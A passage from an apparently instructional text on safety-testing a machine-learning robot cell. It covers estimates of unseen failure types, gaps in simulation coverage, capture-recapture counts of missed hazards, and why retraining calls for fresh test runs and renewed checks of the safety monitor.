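In the pilot of the invented cell, 3,000 random runs produced five failures. Suppose a badly placed box caused two of them and the other three each had a different cause. The estimated probability of a failure of a type not yet seen is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The pilot's estimate of θ was 0.17%, so more than half of θ may come from failure types that the engineers haven't seen. The 0.1% is already included in θ, which covers failures of every type, but the list of hazards doesn't yet account for it.

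For the later runs, which the engineers divided between groups, each group needs its weight wᵢ:

Σ wᵢ f₁ᵢ/nᵢ

Here f₁ᵢ is the number of failure types that occurred exactly once in the whole campaign, in group i. Suppose the 232 failures include four such types, one in the dark, one with a hidden hand and two in ordinary cycles. The estimate is then 0.021% of cycles, which is about an eighth of θ and corresponds to about 42 risk events a year. The engineers can enter this in the risk model as "cause not yet identified".

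With so few types, the estimate is only rough. If no type occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is no more believable than estimating a zero failure rate because no run failed. Any single type with a probability above 3/n would probably have appeared, but there may be many rarer ones.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the operational profile and that the system stays the same. Runs from an optimiser don't meet the first assumption. An optimiser may repeat one kind of crash hundreds of times, which leaves few types of crash that occur only once and makes the list of hazards look complete.

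The engineers also have to settle on the rule for sorting failures into types before they count, because f₁/n depends on it. The ratio would equal the whole failure rate if they treated every failure as a different type, and zero if they put all failures into one type.

### The loop's blind spot

A simulation campaign can vary only the domain features that its designers put into the model. If none of the simulated people wears a glove the colour of the bench, no number of runs will show how such a glove affects the vision network. The estimate of θ will leave out any failures the glove causes, and so will the Good-Turing estimate, which covers only failures that the simulator can produce.

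Testing a feature over too narrow a range can hide a problem as effectively as leaving the feature out. Adigun and colleagues suggest a range of light levels that starts at 100 lux, but in their example decision tree, violations are very likely when light is below 100 lux. A campaign that used the suggested range would not have tested those conditions.

It helps to define hazards by what the system does wrong, whatever the cause. Werling and colleagues do this when they first list hazards, partly to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The list then includes "the arm moves while a hand is too close" even if nobody has thought of gloves as a cause. Overlooking that cause makes the estimated likelihood too low, but a safeguard against the hazard may still work.

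Engineers can search systematically for behaviours missing from the list by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended action. For the arm's braking, the resulting behaviours are no braking, braking too hard and braking too little. Werling and colleagues recommend combining such methods with data from real use, and know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

If two teams list hazards separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 30 in total. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

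The simulator can also vary things that aren't in the risk model, such as clothing, tools and clutter. Many of these variations will make no difference, but any that cause failures can become new domain features. Huck and colleagues suggest using some simulation runs to test dangers that the formal model predicts and others to search for dangers without it. With 500 runs each, their searches guided by the formal model found more dangerous sequences than either simulation-only method, so the independent search supplements the guided one. They also warn that a simulator can miss real hazards, just as a formal model can miss hazards that appear in simulation.

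For that reason, some of the evidence has to come from outside the simulator. In the cell, engineers can watch people do unscripted work and investigate every real near-miss that no listed condition explains. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that examines every emergency manoeuvre across a fleet of cars, around the clock. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the manufacturer switches the system off there while looking for the cause.

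### Why retraining calls for fresh runs

A retrained network can pass every case the old one failed and still be more dangerous overall. Suppose the engineers retrain the cell's network on the 60 failures with a partly hidden hand, and it passes all 60. In fresh random runs, it fails in 30 of 2,000 hidden-hand cycles, half as often as before. But it also fails in 12 of 10,000 ordinary cycles, up from two. If its failure rate in the dark is unchanged, θ rises from 0.165% to about 0.23%.

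Changing only the random seeds may not be enough, because the network has already trained on those scenes. The engineers should also draw new scenes and keep the final test set away from the people who train the network. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to test data so that it can't influence their work, even indirectly.

The rest of the system also needs retesting, even if it hasn't changed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it during training. A conventional safety monitor used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios, and the team then replayed the drives with the monitor active.

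With twice the usual number of other vehicles, the fifth version of the network caused 26% fewer crashes per kilometre than the second without the monitor. But the monitor prevented only 60% of the fifth version's crashes, compared with 75% of the second's, so with the monitor active, the fifth version crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

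Combining the fifth version's own crash rate with the monitor's success rate for the second version would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over four levels of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues caution that their car was still very unsafe, and present the result as proof that the effect can occur. The result doesn't show how common the effect is in finished products.

The robot cell could have a milder version of this problem. If retraining eliminated every failure involving a partly hidden hand and changed nothing else, risk events would fall by 36%, but contacts would fall by only about 1%, because the emergency stop already prevents nearly all contacts in those cases. The stop's average failure rate during risk events would rise from 2.6% to 4.1%, even though the stop hadn't changed.

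A correction for the simulation gap also applies only to the version of the network tested in the paired trials. Retraining on simulated images can make a network rely on details that exist only in the simulator. Its simulated failure rate may then fall while its real one stays the same, so the engineers need new paired trials before they reuse the correction.
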